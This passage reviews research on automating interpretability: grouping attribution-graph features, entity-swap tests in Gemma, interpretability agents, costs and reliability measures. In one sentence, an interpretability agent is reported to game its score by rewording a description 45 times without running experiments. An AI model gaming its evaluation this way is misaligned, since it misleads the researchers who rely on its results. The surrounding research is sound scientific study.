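Birardi and Paulo tested both Dallas groupings by trying to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the other 49 states. For each question, they suppressed the features for the original state and amplified features from the Dallas graph. A swap succeeded if "Austin" appeared in the model's continuation.

They compared the automatic and human groups with two controls. In the first, they amplified the 10, 21, 100 or 200 most influential features in the Dallas graph. The table shows the most successful of these sets. In the second, they shuffled the group labels among the features in the human annotation. They count 22 features in this annotation here, one more than in the comparison above.

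| Features amplified | States that changed to "Austin" | Average number amplified | Median multiplier when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 | 4.1 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Top 100 by influence | 6 of 49 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Human features, labels shuffled | 0 of 49 | 3.4 | none |

A difference of two states is too small to show that the automatic groups are better. The human groups produced nearly the same result with about 4% as many features and a weaker intervention, so people had found a small set of features that mattered a great deal.

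The experiment compared human and automatic grouping only for the features that were amplified. In every row of the table, the researchers used the automatic groups to suppress the original state, with an average of 1,253 features. The human groups might have done better or worse if people had also chosen which features to suppress.

The success rates also come from a generous search. For the automatic and human groups, the program tried seven combinations of city, state and capital groups, searched for a good strength, and counted a state as a success if any attempt worked. Individual combinations succeeded much less often, at 30.1% for the automatic groups and 26.2% for the human ones. But the search can't explain the whole result, because the shuffled labels had the same seven combinations and never succeeded.

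The top-ranked features were at a disadvantage because the program searched for their best strength but not their best combination. Without labels, they couldn't be divided into city, state and capital features. In an earlier run, Birardi and Paulo had given these features the labels from the automatic groups and let the program try the combinations. The top 200 then succeeded for 82% of the states, the same share as the automatic groups. The researchers dropped this version because the top-ranked features were supposed to be tested without labels, but its result suggests that the labels helped mainly by showing which of the influential features to leave out.

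### Swaps in four subject areas

The full experiment covered US capitals, authors, company founders and painters. In one successful swap, Birardi and Paulo prompted the model for the author of the book featuring Holden Caulfield, suppressed 11 features, and amplified 63 from the graph for Katniss Everdeen. The model's next token became "Suzanne", with a probability of about 95%, and the continuation included *The Hunger Games*.

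Each prompt involved three concepts, such as a character, a book and an author. The table gives success rates when the researchers changed the groups for all three concepts, and when they chose the best combination for each swap. The controls were the matched random and top-ranked sets described earlier. For the random control, the researchers counted the best of three sets for each swap. They searched for the best strength in all cases.

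| Subject | Swaps | All three concepts | Best combination | Random sets | Top-ranked features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 43.1% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 90 | 15.6% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 132 | 25.8% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 11.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did best in every subject, though the evidence for painters is weak. The comparison with top-ranked features covers only 56 of the 90 painter swaps, and the difference could easily be due to chance. For founders, the comparison seems to cover 90 of the 132 swaps, since the published counts don't fit a total of 132.

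The 0.7% for random sets on US capitals is also doubtful. Elsewhere, Birardi and Paulo report that single random sets succeeded in 4.6% of these swaps without any search. The best of three sets can't succeed less often than the average set, so Birardi and Paulo probably scored the two results differently. Both figures are still far below 43.1%.

The column for all three concepts is the fairer comparison with the controls, which had no combinations to choose from. In that column, labelled groups do much better than the controls on US capitals and founders, and better by a smaller margin on authors. The 77.8% for authors depends on knowing which groups to change.

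However, that choice doesn't have to be made separately for every swap. Changing only the book and author groups, at the standard strength, worked in 66.7% of the author swaps. Adding the character group reduced this to 5.6%. For US capitals, changing the state and capital groups worked in 43.6% of swaps, and adding the city group reduced this to 31.5%. Birardi and Paulo explain that input features represent what the model has read, while the other features represent what it should produce. Amplifying a group correctly labeled "Dallas" therefore won't necessarily help produce "Austin".

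The definition of success is fairly loose. A swap can count as successful if a significant word from the new answer appears anywhere in the continuation, or if the first token the model produces is part of that answer. In one successful painter swap, "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6%, and "Georges" was still more likely. The same rule applies to the controls, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them and the labelled groups, but it makes the absolute success rates look better.

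### When the name and the effect differ

Some failures show that a group can have a reasonable name but the wrong effect. When Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" group seems to have represented cities in the state more than its capital. In another swap, they amplified the company group for Oculus to get the name of its founder, Palmer Luckey, but the model's most likely next token was "Rift", an Oculus product.

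The same feature can also get different names in different graphs. Some changes make sense, such as from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". Among features that appeared in two graphs about US capitals, 76.6% kept the same group, 16.2% changed in a sensible way, and 7.3% moved to an unrelated group. In the graphs about authors, 39.7% moved to an unrelated group. Birardi and Paulo think this is partly because their program has trouble matching literary names.

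Labels matter much less for removing the old answer than for producing a new one, as the random groups showed. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, found a similar asymmetry using a different method to choose features. They edited a fact in Gemma 2 2B, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and looked for features whose role in the graph changed. In the original model, these features raised the new answer's logit more than top-ranked features did (9.98 against 5.90 with equal numbers of features). The top-ranked features lowered the old answer's logit about as well or better.

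Friedman and Song included the probe-prompting rules in their software because the rules don't rely on descriptions written by a language model. They expect intervening on supernodes to work better than intervening on a plain list of features, but have not tested this.

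## Having a language model label and group features

ADAG and probe prompting both run extra computations on the features in a graph before grouping them. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu took the simpler approach of giving a language model a short description of each feature and asking it to sort the descriptions into supernodes. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for every step, on graphs computed for Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders.

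### Describing, then sorting

GPT-5 mini receives five passages that activate a feature, along with the tokens the feature most strongly promotes and suppresses. It then writes a label of up to five words and a brief elaboration. On the Dallas prompt, it labeled one feature "Texas (state)". It labeled another "say capital city" because the feature is active on words like "in" and "from" just before a place name and promotes the names of capitals. It labeled a third, which responds to "capital" in texts about loans and markets, "capital (economics)".

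The sorting takes three passes. In each one, GPT-5 mini also sees the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens.

1. It receives the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50. It adds each one to an existing group or leaves it out, and only rarely starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

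The instructions settle in advance many questions that people used to decide graph by graph. Patel and colleagues tell the model to separate features for a concept, features that promote the word for it, and features that suppress that word. They also tell it to ignore punctuation and grammar, and to prefer a specific name like "say California" to "say a place".

A researcher therefore makes these choices once, which is more consistent, but a bad rule then affects every graph. The rule about grammar may be an example. Four of the 15 prompts in the main test depend on sentence structure, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which continues with "are". The instructions make an exception for prompts about grammar in one place but forbid grammatical groups under any circumstances in another.

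Annotating a graph of 40–80 features costs about 5 cents, and annotating one of about 585 features costs about 60 cents. In both cases, the cost is roughly a tenth of a cent per feature.

### Comparison with 15 graphs annotated by people

Patel and colleagues compared their pipeline's groups with those in the 15 human-annotated graphs from the *circuit-tracer* library. A language model first wrote a new description of every group in both sets by summarising the descriptions of its features. The comparison therefore depends on how the features were grouped and not on the names people had chosen for the groups.

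A judge model then completed two tests for each group. In feature detection, it received the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one that belonged to the group. In text detection, it received ten passages and had to pick the five that activated the group's features. The wrong options came from ungrouped features in the same graph.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Groups |
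|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

The pipeline's 14-point lead in feature detection with the top 50 features is weak evidence that its groups are better, because the pipeline groups features by matching their descriptions and this test checks whether the descriptions match. People could also use the edges and the prompt, so they might group features that do the same job but have different descriptions. For example, a judge who saw only the descriptions would probably not pick the "synergy" feature for the Michael Jordan group.

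Text detection is a better test because the judge is given the passages themselves. The full pipeline loses its lead on this test, scoring 70.9% against people's 72.0% when Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge. The test is still not independent of the method, because GPT-5 mini wrote its descriptions from the same kind of passages.

The way wrong options are chosen probably raises the pipeline's feature detection score when it sorts the whole graph. People left most features ungrouped, and some of those would have fitted their groups well, which makes them confusing as wrong options. The full pipeline puts many such features into its groups. This would explain why its score stays between 81% and 83% when it is given 50 to 200 features, then jumps to 93.4% when it is given all of them. The settings with 50 or 100 features are closer to what people did.

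Random groups scored twice as well as guessing in feature detection, although their members had nothing in common. This is probably because the group's description summarises a list that includes the feature the judge has to find.

So GPT-5 mini is about as good as people at forming groups of features that respond to similar text. Neither test measures whether a group helped produce the answer.

In side-by-side examples, the pipeline's groups were more specific than the ones people made. For a French sentence about the season after spring, the pipeline made a group called "say summer", while people had made a broader one for times of year. On a French prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, it found a "say football" group competing with basketball, which was missing from the human version. Nobody tested whether the more specific groups gave readers a better understanding of the model.

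### Finding the unstated state or country

For a test with a known answer, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Half required the model to identify a US state and half a country. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the pipeline had left ungrouped, and in the third it contained no suitable feature.

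Grouping features by their descriptions avoids ADAG's problem of merging Dallas with Texas, since text about the city is easy to distinguish from text about the state in general.

However, GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and could easily have worked out that the missing step was Texas. Patel and colleagues told it to take group names from the feature descriptions rather than the prompt, but we can't tell from the names alone whether it always did. The instructions also repeatedly use cities and states as examples, so they probably suit this task better than most others.

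The interventions are therefore important. Setting the group for the state or country to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group's activation raised it, even on prompts Gemma had originally got wrong. These changes are much milder than those in the earlier Dallas experiment on the same model. Patel and colleagues report no comparison with random groups. Birardi and Paulo found that intervening on random features often suppresses an answer too, so the increases are more convincing than the decreases.

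The graphs were also pruned to just enough nodes to account for 40% of the total influence, so a graph could contain the "Texas" step and still leave out most of what led to the answer.

### The same pipeline on neurons

Patel and colleagues repeated the capitals test with graphs of MLP neurons, built with the software Arora and colleagues wrote for ADAG. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so GPT-5 mini described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and each node received the description that matched the sign of its activation on the prompt.

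The pipeline put 60.2% of transcoder features into groups but only 21.6% of neurons. For the city of Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the transcoder features and none among the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept.

Part of the gap may exist simply because the neuron graphs had more nodes (about 148, versus about 45 in the transcoder graphs), and lower-ranked nodes are less likely to belong in any group. In the 15 human-annotated graphs, the pipeline grouped 54% of the top 50 transcoder features and 45% of the top 150. The 45% figure is still about twice the figure for neurons, so the number of nodes probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

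How neurons are described could also matter. Shone and Dunlap showed that a description of what activates a neuron can miss the word it promotes, as with their "John" neuron. GPT-5 mini was given each neuron's promoted tokens, but it was instructed to treat the activating text as the main evidence.

### High scores on arithmetic with little explanation

The pipeline had a more serious weakness on addition. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers to see whether it would find steps in Gemma like Haiku's two routes, one for the sum's approximate size and one for its final digit.

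It produced groups like "digit 1", "plus sign" and "year digits". A language model classed 65% of all 1,885 group names as referring to tokens in the prompt and 29% as promoting numbers. Only 12 names, fewer than 1%, described a step in the calculation.

Yet the groups scored well on 20 of the graphs, averaging 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. This is the clearest evidence that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not how much it explains. For example, a group of features for the digit 1 is perfectly coherent but explains almost nothing about how the model adds.

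Gemma may add differently from Haiku, so the pipeline didn't necessarily miss the same two routes. But the descriptions were unlikely to reveal any method of addition. Anthropic's researchers had already misinterpreted addition features when looking at ordinary text, and GPT-5 mini has even less evidence, with only five passages per feature. If it describes a feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for dates, careful grouping won't correct the mistake.

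The grouping rules may have made the problem worse. They require the model to discard groups that describe the form of a token, and "ends in 6" could easily count as such a group. Patel and colleagues think better descriptions and grouping instructions might solve the problem, but they haven't tested this.

### Searching 1,000 graphs for surprises

Because the pipeline is cheap, researchers can look for interesting behaviour without choosing a prompt first. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. They kept only cases where Gemma correctly predicted the next word with a probability of at most 80%, and excluded words like "the". Annotating all the graphs would cost around $50, at about 5 cents each.

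GPT-5.4 then rated every annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs for human review and found two interesting.

The first came from the passage "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained groups related to rivers, although the passage didn't mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning ahead, but the river features may have been active simply because roads often follow rivers and many rivers have a North Fork. Testing which explanation is right would require an intervention like the one on the planned rhyme in Haiku's poem.

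In the second example, Gemma had to name the category in which the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes* won an Academy Award. It answered "Animated", and the graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and other films. These groups show several answers competing inside the model, though that is less surprising when the model gives several answers a substantial probability.

Reviewing ten graphs to find two useful ones is a reasonable use of a reviewer's time, but nobody reviewed ten random graphs for comparison or checked how many of the other 990 were interesting. GPT-5.4 also lacked information it needed to judge some of its criteria. It had to judge whether the groups formed a chain of reasoning, but its input template lists only the groups and some feature descriptions, not the arrows between the groups.

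### Ignoring layer, position and effect

GPT-5 mini gets almost no information from the graph except the ranking by influence. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline does not use each feature's layer, its position in the prompt or the features' effects on each other.

These omissions can make a group hard to use in a diagram. A "Texas" group might combine features on the word "Dallas" in early layers with features on the last word in late layers. If the "capital" features lie in between, the diagram would need arrows in both directions, and a reader couldn't tell which step came first. Two features with the same description can also have opposite effects on another group. A reader may be able to see this from the list of suppressed tokens when a feature acts directly on the output, but not when it acts through other features.

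### Schemas that use the model's own computation

An earlier project shows that a little information from the model can help a lot. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) looks for task circuits that distinguish between token positions. To combine results from many prompts, a program needs a way to match their token positions. The event that lasted from 1453 to 14-something might be a "war" in one prompt and the "Black Plague", which takes up more tokens, in another.

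Haklay, Orgad and colleagues solved this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. The war and the plague would both be labelled "subject". Designing a schema normally takes a person who knows the task and the model, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do it. It drafted three schemas from different samples of prompts, merged them into one, and applied the result to each prompt.

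Claude wrote its first schemas from the text alone. For the date task, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span. The researchers then marked the tokens that mattered most to the model being studied, using each token's embedding and the gradient of the outcome. With these marks, Claude split the year into its first two and last two digits, as the human designers had. The split matters because the model has to compare only the last two digits.

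The researchers evaluated each schema by how often the circuit it led to, run on its own, predicted the same next token as the full model. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, schemas made with the marks did about as well as schemas made by people, and slightly better when Llama had to pick the right name. This is stronger evidence than the detection scores above because it depends on the studied model's behavior rather than on a second language model's judgment of the labels.

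The automation was less dependable than it appears from the results. A run counted as successful if at least 90% of the prompts fitted the schema, and the researchers discarded the rest. They usually needed up to three attempts to get one successful run. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B never met the standard.

### Agents that test their descriptions

GPT-5 mini writes each feature description in one attempt. An agent can instead propose a description, run experiments on the feature, and revise the description based on the results.

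Goodfire used agents in this way to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model that saw only a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's activation token by token, and replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Finally, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

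The first test is fairly easy, since random text rarely has much to do with a neuron's subject. The second is the most relevant to circuit tracing because it measures how much the description's omissions affect the model, though it covers only strong activations. A description could pass the third test by covering one of a neuron's roles and omitting another. All three test a general description of a neuron, but a graph needs a description of what the neuron did on one prompt.

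It is less clear that experimenting produces better descriptions than a single attempt. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) let an agent revise each description up to four times, testing it on 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 that should not. They ranked all the versions by seven measures. A revised version came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance, so these totals don't show that revising usually helps. Some revisions were still clear improvements, such as one made after the agent found that a supposed technology feature responded to informal French.

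Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with human experts and with Delphi, a standard tool that writes each description in one attempt. On 27 features from Gemma 2 2B, the agent averaged 81.6%, Delphi 83.8% and the experts 67.6%. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

The experts' low score reflects the scoring method more than the quality of their descriptions. For one feature, a person wrote that it responds to parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59% on detecting active passages. Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne explain that people had covered weaker and less typical activations, which made their descriptions more accurate but harder for a language model to apply. Their agent also learned to optimize for the score, at one point rewording a description 45 times in a row without running another experiment.

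### Agents that investigate whole circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six published circuits and asked it to explain each one. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, chose its own experiments and used about 14 tool calls to study each component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, much as GPT-5 mini groups features.

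The agent's results were often close to the published explanations, but overall it did no better than a single request that supplied a fixed set of experimental results. Agreement with published work was also a poor test, because Claude could recite from memory the circuit for picking the right name, including the numbers of individual heads, and because the published answers weren't always right. One head that researchers had labelled as attending to the previous token gave that token the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary passages.

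Haklay, Prakash and colleagues therefore tested the groups on the model itself. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's predictions very little. They measured how much each swap changed the predictions and scored each grouping with the silhouette measure that Arora and colleagues had used for ADAG. On the five tasks, the human groups scored from 0.02 to 0.21. The agent's groups averaged from −0.13 to 0.07, better than random groups but below the human score on every task. These results contrast with the detection scores for GPT-5 mini's groups, although the models, components and tasks were different.

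In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers whose circuits follow from the programs they implement, which reduced the risk of memorised answers. The best agent chose the right role from five options for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Its more detailed explanations were less reliable, and no model averaged more than 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses but tested them poorly, with incomplete plans, faulty code or unresolved questions.

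In these experiments, someone had already found the circuit. *MechRL* (2026) instead uses an agent to search for a circuit, but the agent doesn't interpret it.

*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, describes the closest thing to an automated investigation of an attribution graph. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features, and several agents follow the graph from node to node to answer it. The agents can also change features to test an idea. On three tasks, including getting a model to reveal knowledge it had been fine-tuned to hide, the system matched or beat specialised methods that don't use the graph. Success on these tasks is easier to check than the quality of a diagram, but an agent can reach the right answer and still misdescribe the mechanism behind it.

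*Agentic Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lange, 2026) proposes agents that would trace circuits from start to finish as a human researcher does, including testing their hypotheses and improving the feature dictionary. The project has announced its aims but no results. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that agents can already run the experiments and that reviewing and trusting their work is harder. The speaker's team is building another agent to do the reviewing.

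## Cost and reliability compared

Influence ranking and PIE select which features to keep. ADAG, probe prompting and language-model grouping sort features into named groups, usually after a ranking has reduced the graph. An empty cell in the table means there is no published figure.

| Method | Human time | Money or compute | Still set by hand | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
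| Human annotation | 1–2 hours per graph | | Labels, groups, what to leave out | 38 of 49 states changed to "Austin", with four features amplified on average | Slow, and tests may not reveal a missing group |
| Influence ranking | | Seconds to about two minutes per graph, including computing the graph | Pruning thresholds | Rank correlation of 0.72 with measured effects | No labels or groups, and no distinction between helping and hindering |
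| Causal-core selection (PIE) | | A third fewer features to describe | Number of features, contrasting prompts, outcome measure | 100 chosen features did as well as about 4,000 random ones | 50 features kept only about a third of the preference for the right name |
| Behavioural clustering (ADAG) | | | Number of groups | Removing groups changed the Dallas answer as their labels suggested | Dallas and Texas merged, and no comparison with random groups |
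| Probe prompting | | 14–24 minutes per graph on one graphics card | Rules, list of function words, check of the concepts | 40 of 49 states changed to "Austin", against none with shuffled human labels | Tests cover only two-step factual questions |
| Language-model grouping | | $0.05–$0.60 per graph | Grouping instructions, pruning threshold | Right state or country found in 97 of 100 graphs | Coherent groups that explained almost nothing about addition |

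Only human annotation has a figure for human time, although every automatic method needs somebody to set it up and check the results.

### What 1,000 graphs cost

Annotating 1,000 graphs by hand takes 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-hours, at one to two hours per graph. The upper end may be more realistic, since Birardi and Paulo cite a report that an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours per prompt.

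The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* would annotate the same number of graphs for about $50 if each had 40–80 features, or about $600 if each had around 585. The $600 figure is the fairer comparison with human work because the comparison with human annotators used graphs of about that size. Annotating the larger graphs would take roughly 728 million input tokens and 214 million output tokens. At an assumed rate of $50 an hour for a researcher's time, annotation by hand would cost $50,000–$100,000, or about 80 to 170 times the $600 figure.

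Probe prompting mainly uses computing time. Birardi and Paulo report that computing the graph, running the probe prompts and grouping the features takes 14 to 24 minutes per graph on a single L4 graphics card. A thousand graphs would take one card 10 to 17 days.

These figures exclude the cost of training the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 H100 hours for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for Gemma 2 9B. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $630 for the 2B model and $11,500 for the 9B. For the 9B model, the dictionary would cost about 19 times as much as having a language model annotate 1,000 dense graphs. Annotating by hand requires a dictionary too, so including it doesn't change the difference in cost between human and machine annotation, but it could take up most of the budget for studying a new model.

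Patel and colleagues avoided the expense of training transcoders by downloading Google's. They also took the text that activates each feature from Neuronpedia, so they didn't have to run the model over a large amount of text to find it. ADAG needs no dictionary when it works on neurons.

Nobody has published a figure for the other missing cost, which is checking. Lindsey and colleagues said that a trained person can find the key mechanisms in a good graph in under ten minutes. If checking a machine-made annotation took ten minutes, 1,000 graphs would need about 167 hours, or $8,300 at the rate assumed above. Checking would still be 6 to 12 times faster than annotating the graphs by hand, but it would cost about 14 times as much as running the language model. Testing the groups by intervention would take longer.

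A survey of 1,000 graphs therefore takes little work only if people don't read most of them, as in the search through Wikipedia passages, where they reviewed ten.

### Four meanings of reliability

The papers behind these methods use different tests, partly because a reliable annotation can mean at least four things:

- **Agreement with people:** the program forms the groups that a person would have formed.
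- **Readability:** someone who sees a group's description can tell which features or texts belong to it.
- **Causal effect:** changing the group changes the model's answer in the way its label suggests.
- **Stability:** similar groups appear when the prompt, the settings or the annotator changes slightly.

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, GPT-5 mini's groups for addition were readable but uninformative.

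None of the three grouping methods seems to have a published score for how closely its groups match human ones, so their agreement with people is hard to judge. The researchers instead compared how readable the groups were, how well they were described, or how well they redirected an answer. It would be easy to measure agreement directly, for example as the share of feature pairs that both the person and the program put in the same group.

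There also seems to be no published figure for how closely two people agree when they annotate the same graph. This makes a program's disagreement with a person hard to interpret, because two experts might disagree just as much, especially about how broad a group of features should be.

The human reference is also small. Its 15 annotated graphs, all from Gemma 2 2B, contain about 100 groups and 500 features. With so few groups, differences of a point or two in the detection scores mean little. Beyond those graphs, researchers rely on a few well-known tasks, and all three grouping methods were tested on questions about state capitals. Birardi and Paulo developed their rules on these questions and acknowledge that the rules may fit them too closely. They therefore tried the same rules on questions about authors, founders and painters, with mixed success.

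Language-model grouping has the best evidence of readability, since Patel and colleagues tested its groups and human-made groups in the same way, although language models judged both. PIE also has readability scores, but for single features, and probe prompting has only a score that favors its own rules.

Probe prompting has the strongest causal evidence, because Birardi and Paulo compared its groups with matched sets of random and top-ranked features. No published intervention tests of ADAG or language-model grouping include a comparison with random groups.

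Evidence on stability is patchy. For influence ranking, Parekh found that the edges kept under two pruning settings overlapped by only about a third on average. The code for probe prompting gives the same result every time if the probe prompts are fixed, but nearly 40% of the features shared across graphs about different authors moved to an unrelated group. Patel and colleagues tried other judge models, but they used GPT-5 mini to make all their groups and acknowledge that they didn't test another annotator.

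No method has undergone all four tests. Probe prompting comes closest, but it lacks an independent readability test, and Birardi and Paulo had only one human-annotated graph to compare it with. Researchers could compare the methods by running language-model grouping and probe prompting on the 15 annotated graphs, then applying the same readability tests and interventions to their groups and the human ones. Language-model grouping would cost about $9, at 60 cents per graph, and probe prompting should take about six hours on one graphics card.

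### Circuits across prompts and tasks

The most thorough evidence on stability comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), a study of circuits in general. It measures whether the same units recur in a circuit across examples of a task (consistency) and whether the circuit matters more for its own task than for others (specificity).

They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, picking the right name to end a sentence, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit, S, contained every unit that made this cut in at least half of the examples. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, then

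reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

So a reuse of 80% means that, on average, four fifths of an example's circuit belongs to the shared one. To measure specificity, they removed circuits and tested the model on 200 new examples:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing other tasks' circuits lowers addition accuracy by 58 points on average, then the addition circuit contains little that is specific to addition.

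Li and Subramani did all this with two attribution methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between two prompts, and RelP is the one-pass method that ADAG uses.

| Units | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

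Circuits made of heads and MLPs are consistent but hardly specific, because different tasks use many of the same parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 units belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Neuron circuits are more specific but less consistent. Few neurons recur across a task's examples, but removing those that do usually damages that task much more than removing another task's neurons does. The task of picking the right name was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

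Neurons may be reused so little partly because the circuits are large. Ten per cent of a model's neurons is at least 22,900, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Many neurons near the cut-off may have little to do with the task, and so would vary from one example to the next. But Li and Subramani tried circuit sizes from 1% to 30%, and neurons were much less consistent than heads and MLPs at every size.

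The choice of attribution method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For heads and MLPs, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Differences between circuits from two papers may therefore come mainly from the methods.

Using features instead of neurons doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a smaller experiment on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about equally specific. The experiment didn't include transcoder features, which circuit tracing normally uses, but there is no obvious reason to expect their results to be very different.

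Grouping features into supernodes might help. Haiku used different features for "during" on different prompts, and a comparison of single features would count this as inconsistency even if the same kind of step occurred each time. If supernodes recurred across examples and still mattered mainly for their own task, they would have both properties Li and Subramani were looking for. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with supernodes. It would need thousands of annotated graphs, so it would be a good use for cheap automatic grouping.

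### Explanations of untrained networks

Another way to test a method is to apply it to a system that has nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance, found signals in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

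The paper gives a similar example with an untrained version of BERT, an early language model. Its weights were random, so it had learned nothing about language. Yet when it processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity had some success at separating positive reviews from negative ones. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. The harder cases are results that look strong compared with chance but are no stronger than those from a random network.

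Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes, some with trained weights and some with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of features from the random models scored about as well as those of features from the trained models.

One likely reason is that a random network still passes along information about the input word. A dictionary can then contain an easily described feature for "Texas" even though the network has learned nothing about Texas. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing results with those from random models.

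This weakens the readability scores in particular. Patel and colleagues showed that their groups were much more coherent than random groups from the same graph, so the sorting worked. But the groups may not reflect anything the model learned, since a language model could probably sort word features from an untrained network into coherent groups too. None of the three grouping methods seems to have been tested on a randomised model.

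*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder forms of randomisation, such as resetting one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model. These might suit circuit tracing better, because a fully random model produces no meaningful answer to explain.

This criticism applies less to the entity swaps. A random network doesn't encode the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California, so swapping its features should almost never produce the right city. Birardi and Paulo cite Heap and colleagues' result as a reason to test causal effects against matched random features.

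But causal tests can support several incompatible explanations of an answer when several pathways could each produce it, a problem the paper calls overdetermination. For example, a few features chosen by hand and a much larger set chosen automatically could both make Gemma output "Austin", so success with either set doesn't show that the model normally relies on that set.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong, all of which have appeared in circuit tracing:

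- The estimate may depend on arbitrary settings, as when different pruning thresholds keep different edges.
- The best available explanation may still fit badly, as when error nodes carry much of the influence.
- Several explanations may fit equally well, as may be true of addition by lookup table and addition along a helix.
- The test may measure something other than what the researcher claims, as when a readability score serves as evidence that a group explains the answer.

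Comparing a model with a random network mainly shows when a test does not match the claim it is meant to support. Repeating the analysis with other settings helps with unstable estimates. To choose between explanations that fit equally well, researchers need new interventions for which the explanations predict different results.

### Model sizes and laboratory priorities

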